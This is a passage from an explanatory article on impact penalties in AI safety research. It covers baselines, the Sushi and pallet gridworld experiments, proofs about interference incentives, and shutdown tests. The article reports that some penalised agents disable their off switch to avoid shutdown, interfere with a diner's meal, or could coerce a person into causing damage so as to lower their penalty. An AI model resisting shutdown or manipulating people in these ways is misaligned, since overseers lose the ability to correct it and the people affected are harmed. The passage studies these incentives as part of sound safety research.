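There are two possible future tasks, to be in $x_0$ and to be in $x_1$. Their values are as follows.

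| From | Task 0 (goal $x_0$) | Task 1 (goal $x_1$) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | 1 | $\gamma$ |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 |

An agent that follows the baseline policy receives the auxiliary reward for $x_0$ once and then the reward for $x_1$ forever. The factors $(1-\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ cancel, which leaves

$$W_{\pi'}(x_0) = r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) + \gamma\beta F(1).$$

An agent that always takes $b$ stays in $x_0$ and has

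$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(x_0) = r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) + \gamma\beta\,\big(F(0) + \gamma F(1)\big).$$

The agent that holds the belt still does better if $F(0) + \gamma F(1) > F(1)$, which rearranges to

$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1).$$

The left side is what the agent loses by letting the event happen, because task 0 then becomes impossible. The right side is what it loses by preventing the event, because task 1 is then one step further away. A one-step delay is a small loss, so the condition is easy to meet.

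Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and equally likely tasks, so that $F(0) = F(1) = 0.5$. The condition is $0.5 > 0.05$, and the reward in $x_0$ is $0.1 \cdot (0.5 + 0.45)\,\beta = 0.095\beta$. The values are

$$W_{\pi'}(x_0) = 0.095\beta + 0.45\beta = 0.545\beta, \qquad W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(x_0) = 0.095\beta + 0.855\beta = 0.95\beta.$$

The agent gets about 75% more reward for stopping the event than for letting it happen. To remove the incentive by changing $F$, the designer would have to make task 1 at least ten times as likely as task 0, or at least a hundred times as likely with $\gamma = 0.99$. A designer who knew that people would almost never want the uneaten dish could do that, but a general-purpose reward is meant to work without such knowledge.

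### Comparing with a world in which the event also happens

Both the future-task reward and the starting-state penalty lower the agent's score when the diner eats, because neither formula accounts for the fact that the diner would have eaten anyway. An inaction baseline accounts for it by comparing the actual world with one in which the agent does nothing. The diner eats in both worlds, so the meal adds nothing to the difference between them.

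In a deterministic environment, let $I(s)$ be the state that follows $s$ if the agent takes the noop. The initial inaction baseline applies $I$ to the starting state $t$ times, while the stepwise inaction baseline applies it once to the previous state:

$$s'_t = I^t(s_0) \quad \text{(initial)}, \qquad s'_t = I(s_{t-1}) \quad \text{(stepwise)}.$$

In the three-state model, where the agent starts in B and the meal happens in the next step, both baseline states are E. With undiscounted truncated relative reachability, the penalties after that step are as follows.

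| Baseline | Baseline state | Diner eats the sushi | Agent takes the dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | B | $\tfrac{2}{3}\beta$ | 0 |
| Initial inaction | E | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | E | 0 | 0 |

Letting the diner eat incurs no penalty, now or later, because the baseline state remains E. The agent therefore gains nothing by taking the dish. With this measure, taking the dish isn't penalized either, though whether it should be is a separate question.

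On a longer belt, where the dish has, say, three squares to travel, the two baselines give the same result in different ways. The initial inaction baseline compares the real restaurant with a simulated one in which the agent has stood still from the beginning and the dish has moved as far as the real dish. The stepwise baseline restarts the simulation from the real restaurant at every step and runs it for one step, so the dish moves one square in both. With either baseline, when the dish reaches the diner, she eats it in both the real restaurant and the simulation.

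The result does not depend on using relative reachability as the deviation measure. If the agent always takes the noop, the current state and the baseline state are identical at every step. The usual deviation measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, whether truncated or absolute) are zero when the two states are identical and are never negative. Doing nothing therefore has a no-reward value of 0 and every other policy has a value of 0 or less, so there is no interference incentive. This argument fails for the starting-state baseline because other things can move the state away from $s_0$ even when the agent does nothing.

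The two inaction baselines differ once the agent has acted. Under the stepwise baseline, doing nothing from any state onwards incurs no penalty, whatever the agent did before. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* cites this property as a reason for choosing it. Under the initial inaction baseline, an agent that has changed something can keep being penalized for the difference even while it does nothing, which may lead it to undo its own work. However, the comparison still includes the consequences of the agent's earlier actions. Krakovna and colleagues preferred the stepwise baseline in 2018 but recommended the initial one in 2020 because it catches delayed effects more reliably.

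Krakovna was not satisfied with the initial baseline either. She pointed out on AXRP that if an agent works continuously, the real world grows less and less like one in which the agent never acted, so the comparison becomes less relevant. The penalty also depends on how long ago the agent started. She considered resetting the baseline whenever the agent completes a subtask, but thought this ad hoc.

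### People who react to the agent

The formal definition differs from an older informal idea, "clinginess", when an agent pursues a task, because people can then react to what it does, whereas inaction gives them nothing to react to. Alexander Turner, lead author of *Conservative Agency*, discussed clinginess in *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, a post on the Alignment Forum. A clingy agent avoids having certain effects and also stops other people from having them. Turner attributes this partly to impact measures that treat people as mere objects in the world.

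An agent that takes a diner's sushi is both clingy and interfering. An agent that puts melting ice in the freezer is interfering, but calling it clingy is a stretch, since no person was melting the ice. More important, clinginess includes a case that the formal definition of interference leaves out. For example, a machine might push a vase to the left as part of its work, and a person might then decide to break the vase, which she could not have done if the machine had left it where it was. The vase would have stayed intact if the machine had done nothing, so a penalty with the initial inaction baseline counts the broken vase against the machine, even though the person decided to break it. The machine can lower its penalty by keeping her away from the vase.

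There is no interference incentive here by the 2020 definition, because without a task the machine would not have touched the vase, and doing nothing would have been as good as any other policy. The inaction baseline removes the incentive to stop what people would have done anyway, but it leaves an incentive to control how they respond to the agent.

Turner's solution was to have the agent run two simulations at each turn of its plan. In the first it acts and then stops, and in the second it stops one turn earlier. The agent is penalized for effects that appear only in the first simulation and also happen under the full plan. By his account, this penalizes the agent once for each of its own effects and never for the person's.

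The drawback is that the agent can now get people to do the damage for it. It could threaten the person until she breaks the vase, and under the penalty the broken vase would count as her doing. Turner saw no way to distinguish coerced choices from free ones without making value judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable. He concluded that impact measures lie on a continuum. At one end, the agent is penalized for everything that follows from its actions, so it gains by restricting other people. At the other, it is penalized only for what it does directly, which is safe only if it can't or won't manipulate anyone.

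A commenter on the post questioned the first half of this trade-off. Keeping people in stasis is itself a large departure from the world in which the agent did nothing, so a penalty that includes people's reactions might instead lead the agent to avoid influencing them. The outcome presumably depends on what the deviation measure counts and how easily the agent can control people. Neither Turner nor the commenter tested this.

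### A reference agent that has to arrive as well

The future-task reward has no baseline state to replace, so Krakovna and colleagues added one by introducing a reference agent. After $T$ steps of the current task, our agent is in state $s_T$. The reference agent has followed the baseline policy from $s_0$ for the same number of steps and is in state $s'_T$. The method then draws a future task $i$ and simulates both agents taking the best route to the goal $g_i$. If one arrives first, it waits, and our agent receives the reward of 1 only when both are there.

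If the diner has eaten the sushi in the reference world, the reference agent can never reach a state with an uneaten dish. Our agent then gets no reward for such a state, even if it is holding the dish. The reference agent thus filters out every task that would have become impossible by default.

Let $n$ be the number of steps our agent needs to reach the goal and $n'$ the number the reference agent needs. Since the reward arrives when the slower agent does, the value of a future task is

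$$V_i(s_T, s'_T) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(n,\, n')}\big].$$

In a deterministic environment both step counts are fixed numbers. Because $\gamma$ is less than 1, the larger exponent gives the smaller value, and the formula simplifies to

$$V_i(s_T, s'_T) = \min\big(V_i(s_T),\, V_i(s'_T)\big).$$

The agent gets credit for a future task only up to the level that doing nothing would have left it.

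This changes the outcome of the two-state example. After one step, the reference agent is in $x_1$. If our agent has let the event happen, it is also in $x_1$, and both can do task 1 immediately. If our agent has stayed in $x_0$, task 0 is worth $\min(1, 0) = 0$ and task 1 is worth $\min(0.9, 1) = 0.9$. With equally likely tasks and $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are as follows.

| Policy | No reference agent | With reference agent |
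|---|---|---|
| Let the event happen ($a$) | $0.545\beta$ | $0.545\beta$ |
| Prevent it ($b$) | $0.95\beta$ | $0.5\beta$ |

With the reference agent, the default policy of letting the event happen is worth $r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) + \gamma\beta F(1)$, and preventing it is worth $r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) + \gamma^2\beta F(1)$. Since $\gamma^2$ is less than $\gamma$, the agent does not gain by preventing the event, whatever the distribution of future tasks.

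The result is almost the same thing as relative reachability. For a goal that is $n$ steps away for our agent and $n'$ steps away for the reference agent, the truncated relative reachability penalty is $\max(0, \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n)$, and

$$\max(0,\ \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n) = \gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'}).$$

The last term is the new future-task reward, which equals $\gamma^{n'}$ minus the penalty. $\gamma^{n'}$ depends only on the reference agent, whose path our agent can't influence. So our agent can raise the reward at a given step only by lowering the penalty.

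This holds in the two-state example. An agent that stays in $x_0$ while the reference agent is in $x_1$ has a relative reachability penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 0.1) = 0.05$. The future tasks have an average value of 0.5 to the reference agent, and our agent receives an average of $0.5 - 0.05 = 0.45$.

Krakovna told AXRP that she found this reassuring. Relative reachability had seemed intuitively right to her but somewhat ad hoc, and now a derivation that started from future tasks had led to nearly the same formula. The baselines still differ, since the 2018 paper favoured the stepwise baseline and the reference agent follows the initial one.

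### The proof

Proposition 2 of the 2020 paper says that, in a deterministic environment, no policy has a higher no-reward value than the baseline policy:

$$W_\pi(s_0) \leq W_{\pi'}(s_0) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

The proof starts by writing out the left side. At step $T$, policy $\pi$ has brought the agent to $s_T$ and the baseline policy has brought the reference agent to $s'_T$. Write $n_{i,T}$ and $n'_{i,T}$ for the number of steps that our agent and the reference agent then need to reach the goal of task $i$. Adding up the discounted future-task rewards gives

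$$W_\pi(s_0) = \beta(1-\gamma) \sum_{T=0}^{\infty} \sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{T + \max(n_{i,T},\, n'_{i,T})}.$$

The larger of two numbers is at least as large as either of them, so the exponent is at least $T + n'_{i,T}$. A higher power of $\gamma$ is a smaller number. Putting $n'_{i,T}$ in place of the maximum can therefore never make a term smaller:

$$W_\pi(s_0) \leq \beta(1-\gamma) \sum_{T=0}^{\infty} \sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{T + n'_{i,T}}.$$

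The policy $\pi$ no longer appears on the right, which depends only on the path of the reference agent. What remains is to show that the right side is the value of the baseline policy. An agent that follows the baseline policy is in $s'_T$ at step $T$, exactly where the reference agent is. Both need $n'_{i,T}$ steps to reach the goal, so the larger of the two counts is that same number, and

$$\beta(1-\gamma) \sum_{T=0}^{\infty} \sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{T + n'_{i,T}} = W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

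If neither agent can ever reach a goal, the number of steps to reach it is infinite and the term is zero on both sides. The proof holds for any $F$, so the designer can weight the future tasks in any way without creating an interference incentive.

Determinism matters most when the agent and the reference agent behave the same way. If chance plays a part, the argument no longer holds, because a person may walk in and eat the sushi while the agent does nothing, but not in the separate simulation where the reference agent also does nothing.

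The proof also applies the factor $1-\gamma$ at every step, but the method uses a factor of 1 in a state that ends the task, so the proof covers only episodes that never end. If the agent can end the episode while the dish is still on the belt, it collects the full value of the dish-related tasks at that moment, because the reference agent can still do them too. An agent that does nothing loses those tasks when the diner eats the dish. Ending the episode early can therefore beat the default policy, which technically meets the definition of an interference incentive, even though the agent would not have to touch the dish.

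No policy is better than the default, but the inequality is not strict, so others may be equally good. In the two-state example, this happens if people will only ever want task 0, since $F(1)$ is then zero and both policies are worth $r_{\text{aux}}(x_0)$. The agent is then indifferent between stopping the event and leaving it alone, so a small difference, such as a slightly shorter route to the goal, can decide what it does.

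## What did trained agents do in the sushi experiments?

By the calculations so far, an agent with a starting-state penalty should take the sushi, and an inaction baseline should remove its reason to. Krakovna and colleagues tested this by training agents in the Sushi gridworld for their paper on relative reachability, and again for their 2020 paper on future tasks. Turner and colleagues ran a similar test with a moving pallet. Most of these agents learned by tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table estimating the total reward that will follow each action in each state, and corrects the estimates as it gains experience.

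### Three baselines and three deviation measures

The results below come from the 2019 revision of the relative reachability paper, which first appeared in 2018. Krakovna and colleagues combined each of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. Counting the discounted, undiscounted, truncated and absolute versions, they tested eight penalties with each baseline, for a total of 24 combinations.

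Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It began by acting at random, did so less often over the first 9,000 episodes, and always took the action it estimated to be best in the last 1,000. It also learned which states it could reach, starting from the assumption that no state leads to any other and adding the shortest paths it found as it moved around. A perfect model supplied the outcome of every noop, so the agent did not have to learn what would happen without it.

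Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 training runs and scaled them so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the undesired behaviour. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 on Sushi and 0 on Box, where the agent has to push a box out of its way.

| Deviation measure | Sushi, starting-state baseline | Sushi, either inaction baseline | Box, any baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | No interference | Near 1 | 0 |
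| Relative reachability | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Attainable utility | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

The two routes to the goal earn the same reward, so an agent with no penalty has no reason to prefer either, and it usually happened to leave the dish alone. Agents trained with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty and the starting-state baseline consistently interfered with the dish. Discounting and the choice between truncated and absolute versions of the penalties made little difference.

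The zeros are strong evidence because each score is the best from eight values of $\beta$. A 0 therefore means that none of the eight did better, including $\beta = 0.1$, at which the 50-point goal was worth 500 times as much as a full unit of deviation.

The scores near 1 are less informative, because picking the best of eight averages favors lucky runs. Suppose a penalty had no effect on the agent's route, as the three-state model suggests for undiscounted truncated relative reachability with an inaction baseline. If each agent left the dish alone with probability 0.8, averages over 20 runs would typically vary by about 0.09, and the best of eight would be around 0.93. Some of the apparent improvement on 0.8 may come from this selection.

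### Why unreachability passed

Unreachability passed on Sushi even with the starting-state baseline, because the penalty is always at its maximum in that setting. Both routes take the same time, so a constant penalty adds up to the same total on each and favours neither.

On the Box board, from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the same property makes the agent careless. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. The shortest path to the goal pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer path pushes it to the right. Strictly speaking, the push to the right is also irreversible, because the agent can push the box back but then ends up on the wrong side of it. Unreachability reaches its maximum after either push, so the agent takes the shorter path. It scored 0 with all three baselines, no better than an agent with no penalty.

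Relative reachability and attainable utility give a larger penalty for the corner, because pushing the box there makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable. A designer who tested only on Sushi would have approved of unreachability with a starting-state baseline, even though the agent's behavior there had nothing to do with respecting the diner's meal.

Even on Sushi, whether the agent passed depended on the design of the board. In Krakovna's June 2018 account of the first experiments, an agent penalized for losing access to the starting state took the dish off the belt, even though this earned no reward. That version had no goal square. After Krakovna and colleagues redesigned the board and added one, an agent with the same kind of penalty passed.

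### When taking the dish requires a detour

In the 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues changed the board so that the route through the sushi was longer than the direct route to the goal. The agents that learned exact values used a discount of 0.99, so each extra step reduced the value of reaching the goal by about 1 percent. Unlike in 2019, an agent that took the dish therefore gave up some task reward.

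They also chose $\beta$ differently, taking the highest of eight values between 0.3 and 1,000 at which the agent still collected the full task reward. This makes the auxiliary reward about as strong as the task allows, without using any information about whether the agent took the dish. A good result on Sushi therefore can't come from choosing $\beta$ to produce it, as it could in 2019.

The agent also lacked a perfect model of the noop. It used its own experience to predict what would follow if it did nothing in a given state, and where it had not yet tried doing nothing, it assumed that the state would stay the same. Krakovna and colleagues got similar results with an exact model. The assumption could still cause interference elsewhere, because an agent that expects the dish to stay on the belt by default has much the same reason to protect it as one with a starting-state baseline. These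 agents had probably tried the noop in most of the states that mattered, since they explored for tens of thousands of episodes.

The experiments compared four conditions: no added reward, a reversibility reward for being able to return to the starting state, and the future-task reward with and without the reference agent. The future-task reward was computed in two ways. The exact version stored a separate value for reaching each goal from each state. The other used a universal value function approximator, a neural network that takes a state and a goal and estimates how easily the agent can get from one to the other. The network had one hidden layer of 30 units for the state and another for the goal.

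Three further kinds of board tested for side effects: the Box board, a board with a vase on the shortest path to the goal, and the Soko-coin boards, which are based on the puzzle game Sokoban. Soko-coin boards have two or three coins to collect and the same number of boxes in the way. The coins disappear when the agent collects them, so the task itself is irreversible. The agent can save time by pushing the boxes into places it can't retrieve them from.

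The table gives the average interferences per episode on Sushi and the average side effects per episode on the other boards. The averages cover the last 1,000 episodes of 10 runs for the exact agents and 50 runs for the neural ones.

| Board | No auxiliary reward | Reversibility | Future tasks, exact, no reference agent | Future tasks, exact, reference agent | Future tasks, neural, no reference agent | Future tasks, neural, reference agent |
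|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.12 ± 0.05 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| Soko-coin, 2 boxes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.09 |
| Soko-coin, 3 boxes | 3 | 3 | – | – | 1.04 ± 0.12 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |

Without the reference agent, the exact future-task agent made the detour and took the dish in every episode. Krakovna and colleagues checked the exact agents against value iteration, which calculates the best policy directly, and found that each had learned the best policy for its reward. The reward therefore favoured interference, and better training would not have removed it. With the reference agent added, the future-task agent interfered in none of the episodes.

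The reversibility reward is always 0 on Sushi, so it passed there for the same reason that unreachability did in 2019. On Box and Soko-coin it did no better than no auxiliary reward, because the agent loses the reward as soon as it moves the box or collects a coin and then has no reward left to protect.

The reference agent did not change the number of side effects. In those worlds, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so doing nothing never makes a future task impossible and the reference agent has nothing to filter out.

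The neural agents were less reliable. With the reference agent they still interfered about once in 20 episodes, which the proof for the exact reward does not rule out, since a network only estimates that reward. The margins of error also suggest how the failures were distributed. If they are standard errors over the 50 runs, a margin of 0.07 around 0.64 is what one would expect if about 32 agents took the dish every time and the other 18 never did:

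$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{50}} \approx 0.068.$$

The same pattern would give a margin of 0.03 around 0.05, but the reported margin is 0.01. The remaining interference therefore seems to be occasional and spread over many runs. This inference from the published averages assumes at most one interference per episode.

### A pallet on its way to a person

Turner and colleagues used a board that Gavin Leech and three co-authors had designed in 2018. A pallet moves left towards a person, and the agent can stop it by touching it. The agent earns 1 for reaching its goal and gets a hidden penalty of 2 for stopping the pallet, so doing both scores −1. Their running example is a factory robot that should not get in the workers' way. If the pallet were about to crush the person, stopping it would be right, but the impact penalty would be the same.

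They compared a standard Q-learner with six penalised agents, most of which differed from their preferred design in one choice. The attainable utility agents used 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1. Over 6,000 episodes, one agent learned how well it could pursue each goal. The planning agents then used what it had learned together with a perfect model of the board. For each possible action, they predicted where they would be at the ninth step if they took it and then did nothing, and compared how well they could pursue the goals from there with the baseline. The table also shows results for a second board, Options, which is the Box problem with a crate.

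| Agent | Baseline | Version | Crate kept out of the corner | Pallet left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | None | None | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, planning | Stepwise inaction | Absolute | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, learned without a model | Stepwise inaction | Absolute | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, planning | Stepwise inaction | Truncated | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, planning | Initial inaction | Absolute | Yes | Yes |
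| Relative reachability, planning | Initial inaction | Truncated | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, planning | Starting state | Absolute | Yes | No |

Only the agent with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet. Turner and colleagues reported passes and failures instead of averages because, at suitable settings, the agents' behaviour was all or nothing. The results did not depend on how many steps ahead the planning agents looked, as long as they looked far enough to see the relevant events.

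This test gives separate support for the sushi results. None of the random goals involved pallets or people, yet the agent still went out of its way to hold the pallet back. An absolute penalty applies to every change in how well the agent can pursue those goals, so ordinary motion is enough to trigger the penalty. Turner and colleagues give the moving hands of a clock as an example of a normal process that the starting-state baseline can penalise.

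The two inaction baselines did equally well on the pallet. They differed on only one of the study's five boards, the one where the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt.

### What a few squares leave out

Krakovna and colleagues call their environments simplistic and present the results as a proof of concept. This simplicity makes the cause of the behaviour easy to identify. Krakovna wrote in 2018 that they had designed the conveyor-belt board so that an agent with no penalty would behave correctly. Consistent interference there must therefore come from the penalty. The researchers describe avoiding such interference as a "bare minimum" for a safe and useful agent.

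The diner on the board eats whatever arrives and never reacts to the agent, so the experiments can't show whether an agent would try to control how people respond to its work. That is the part of clinginess that the formal definition of interference leaves out.

The boards are also deterministic. The 2019 method of learning reachability relies on this, because it assumes that an action that once led from one state to another always will. Krakovna and colleagues left random environments to later work. Randomness may give a penalised agent new things to interfere with. In its notes on SafeLife, a larger test environment, Weights & Biases warns that an agent may destroy sources of randomness to keep its surroundings quiet.

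These methods also become harder to run as the number of states grows. Turner and colleagues point out that the work of estimating reachability between every pair of states grows with the square of the number of states, so a board with 1,000 states involves a million pairs. The exact future-task method ran out of memory on the Soko-coin board with three boxes, so the table has no entries for it there.

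In a gridworld, the agent is also always close to anything it can affect. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, an online commentary on the pallet experiment and its companions, added a note about this in June 2021. Damage to nearby objects that an agent physically handles changes how well it can pursue its auxiliary goals. Effects on the other side of the world may not change this, and the penalty would then miss them.

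## Does removing the reward also deter the agent from interfering, and should it?

With an inaction baseline, the trained agents left the sushi and the pallet alone, but their tasks gave them no reason to interfere with either. The experiments therefore don't show what such an agent would do if its task rewarded taking the sushi. That depends on whether taking it incurs a penalty.

### Indifference and deterrence

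In the three-state model, the dish is on the belt (B), the agent has set it aside (O), or the diner has eaten it (E). With the initial inaction baseline, the baseline state is E from the first step on. From E, the agent can reach only E, while from O it can reach all three states. Taking the dish therefore gains the agent two options and loses it none, and the two versions of undiscounted relative reachability give

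$$\text{truncated: } \tfrac{1}{3}(0+0+0) = 0, \qquad \text{absolute: } \tfrac{1}{3}(1+1+0) = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The table extends this to the no-reward values, which are the discounted totals of the penalty alone, for $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Penalty | Let the diner eat | Take the dish and keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, either version | $-6\beta$ | 0 |
| Initial inaction, truncated | 0 | 0 |
| Initial inaction, absolute | 0 | $-6\beta$ |
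| Stepwise inaction, truncated | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction, absolute | 0 | $-0.6\beta$ |

An agent with a truncated penalty and an inaction baseline is indifferent to interfering. If the route through the dish saves it a tenth of a point, it takes the dish, and raising $\beta$ doesn't help because the deviation is zero. Discounting changes this very little. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the deviation is about 0.007 because the agent needs two steps to get from O to E, and at $\beta = 10$ the penalty is less than a tenth of a point per step.

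With the absolute version and the initial inaction baseline, taking the dish is worthwhile only if the task offers more than $6\beta$ points. The stepwise baseline deters the agent less because the agent is penalized only once. After it has set the dish aside, doing nothing leaves the dish where it is, so the current state matches the baseline state again.

All four inaction rows have no interference incentive under the 2020 test, since no policy does better than the default. Proposition 2, the proof for the future-task reward, likewise shows that the agent can't gain by interfering, but not that it would lose.

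### Shutdown as an event that happens by default

Indifference matters most when people are about to switch the agent off. Like the diner's meal, shutdown will happen if the agent does nothing. But an agent that is off can't earn more task reward, so nearly every task gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. Lindner and colleagues point out that this reason is especially strong if the designer rewards the agent at every step for keeping a finished task finished, because shutdown ends those rewards.

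Turner and colleagues built a board to test this, which they call Correction. Krakovna and colleagues call it Survival Incentive. An indicator turns yellow one step before shutdown. If the agent doesn't disable the off switch within the first two steps, the episode ends. The agent can't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to leave the task unfinished.

| Baseline | Version | Krakovna and colleagues | Turner and colleagues |
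|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Truncated | Left the switch alone | – |
| Starting state | Absolute | Left the switch alone | Disabled it |
| Initial inaction | Truncated | Disabled it | Disabled it |
| Initial inaction | Absolute | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |
| Stepwise inaction | Truncated | – | Disabled it |
| Stepwise inaction | Absolute | – | Left the switch alone when planning, disabled it without a model |

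The column for Krakovna and colleagues covers both relative reachability and attainable utility. Turner and colleagues used relative reachability in the third row and attainable utility in all the others. The two groups' results agree where they tested the same inaction baseline.

An example from Turner and colleagues shows why the truncated and absolute versions differ. The only auxiliary goal is to stay on, with a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. With their discount of 0.996, staying on forever is worth $1/(1-0.996) = 250$, and being off is worth 0. The agent is off under the inaction baseline, so disabling the switch puts it 250 above the baseline. The absolute version penalizes all of this gain, and the truncated version penalizes none of it.

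The agent without a model failed because it looked only one step ahead. After doing nothing for one step, it could still disable the switch on the next, so its prospects had hardly changed. In the worked example, the penalty is therefore 1 instead of 250. The planning agents simulated doing nothing for long enough to reach the shutdown, so they received the full penalty.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still defines attainable utility preservation by absolute change, which penalises gains as well as losses, and argues that this helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

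### Comparing with the current state

The two studies got different results with the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that every agent they trained with it left the switch alone, and their explanation is that disabling the switch is probably irreversible. The corresponding agent in the other study disabled the switch unless $\lambda$ was above 1.

Much of this difference may come from how the researchers set the penalty's strength. Krakovna and colleagues kept the best of eight values of $\beta$ for each board, while the table from Turner and colleagues uses a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.67. On the boards Turner and colleagues used, reaching the goal has a negative net reward when $\lambda$ is above 1. An agent with a penalty that strong has little reason to stay on, so leaving the switch alone doesn't show how it would behave if finishing its task had a positive net reward.

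The result also depends on the penalty the agent receives after shutdown. In the comments on Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), adamShimi suggested comparing each possible next state with the current one. Turner replied that he liked this baseline and often came back to it, but that it led to "pretty heavy shutdown avoidance incentives". The agent is on now and could stay on, so letting people switch it off counts as a large loss compared with the current state. In the example above, the penalty is 250 for shutdown and zero for disabling the switch, in both the truncated and the absolute versions. The starting-state baseline gives the same figures, because the agent is on at the start too.

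This argument assumes that the agent is penalized for being off. On the board that Krakovna and colleagues used, shutdown ends the episode, so the agent is penalized for the shut-down state at most once. An agent that disables the switch continues to be penalized for the irreversible change until it reaches the goal. With a large enough $\beta$, the agent therefore does better by accepting shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues caution that their pattern does not hold in the interruption test from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. Neither group reports a test that changes only whether shutdown ends the episode, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

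The current-state baseline also brings back the sushi problem. When the diner eats, the agent goes from B to E, a deviation of $\tfrac{2}{3}$, while taking the dish incurs no penalty. The penalty for the meal applies only once, because E becomes the new reference at the next step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent therefore gains $0.6\beta$ by taking the dish, a tenth of what it gains with the starting-state baseline.

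### The price of deterrence

An absolute penalty has the drawback of also penalizing improvements. In the three-state model, the agent incurs a penalty if the dish is intact when it would otherwise be gone. The penalty for rescuing an object grows with the number of options that object makes possible.

Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant. Its reward is proportional to the production rate, and its penalty is proportional to the mass of waste compared with an idle plant. Several reactions yield the product, some releasing toxic waste and others harmless oxygen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reactions are equally productive, but one releases 10 kilograms of mostly toxic waste and the other releases 30 kilograms of oxygen. Any positive penalty weight makes the system prefer the toxic reaction to the harmless one, and a very large weight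 makes it shut the plant down.

Their other example is a welcome side effect. If the same system found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while doing its job, it should do so, but an impact penalty would discourage it. A truncated penalty might not discourage this if capturing the gas only adds options, but it would give the system no reason to do it.

Both examples depend on what people value, and neither a truncated nor an absolute measure of options contains that information. Designers could add it by choosing which goals to include in the attainable utility measure and how heavily to weight them. Lindner and colleagues note that this brings back the original problem, since a badly chosen set of values would be another misspecified reward.

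### Should the baseline say what ought to happen?

The sushi calculations also apply to events that anyone would want to stop, such as a child falling down a flight of stairs. In B the child is at the top, in O the agent has caught her, and in E she has a permanent injury. If the reachabilities are the same as before, so are the penalties. A starting-state penalty rewards the agent for catching her. With an inaction baseline, a truncated penalty leaves the agent indifferent to catching her, and an absolute one penalizes the rescue. A designer who foresees the accident can outweigh that penalty with task reward, as with the eggs in the omelette, but impact penalties exist because designers can't foresee everything.

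In the comments on Vika's post, adamShimi asked whether an impact measure should therefore assign a value to the baseline. The baseline is sometimes what should happen and sometimes what should not, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. An agent should act differently if the baseline is bad, and be penalized for changing it if it is good.

Krakovna replied, in line with the 2020 paper, that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. Specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which researchers generally try to avoid when designing impact measures. When adamShimi answered that killing someone by doing nothing feels different from not killing someone by doing nothing, Krakovna suggested that the difference came partly from the word "killing". If nobody had deployed the agent and someone had died in the meantime, the death would not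 be part of the agent's impact.

Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen. As a compromise, though, he suggested training a simpler policy that captures normal behaviour and using it as the default in the stepwise baseline. Such a policy might also help where doing nothing is dangerous, as in a moving car.

Stuart Armstrong objected to the deviation measure instead. He thought the pedestrian example showed that impact measures need more "semantic structure", meaning information about what the things in the world are, to recognize that killing a pedestrian is bad but startling a pigeon into flight is fine. Krakovna answered that these effects differ in size and that the deviation measure should reflect this. Hitting the pedestrian removes more options than startling the pigeon, so relative reachability and attainable utility both give it a larger penalty.

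Koen Holtman, another participant, noted that an agent might have to choose between driving over one person, some number of pigeons and some number of cats, and that people have very particular ideas about how those compare. He asked whether tuning a few constants in a measure of lost options could reproduce those ideas. Turner expected that preventing an AI system from seizing power would not need information about these preferences, if the problem had a clean solution. For ordinary side effects, he agreed that some judgments depend on values, such as how to compare pigeons with cats. Krakovna wanted to use as little semantic structure as possible but agreed that some was probably unavoidable. She thought an agent might learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world, and a designer could then build it into the weights on different states.

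Weights of this kind would leave the baseline unchanged and put the values in the deviation measure. This division makes sense for the diner and the child, since both events happen by default and differ only in how much people mind them.

Rohin Shah, first author of the toy-train paper, doubts that an impact measure can be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent any catastrophe) and useful (leaving the agent able to do worthwhile things) all at once. He thinks researchers in this area aim for objectivity and safety and say little about usefulness, and he expects a strong trade-off. The shutdown results fit this expectation. The truncated agents were free to make improvements but disabled their off switch, and the absolute version that prevented this would also penalize improvements. Weights drawn from human judgments might ease the conflict, but the measure would then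 no longer be objective.

### Doing harm, allowing harm and counterfactual harm

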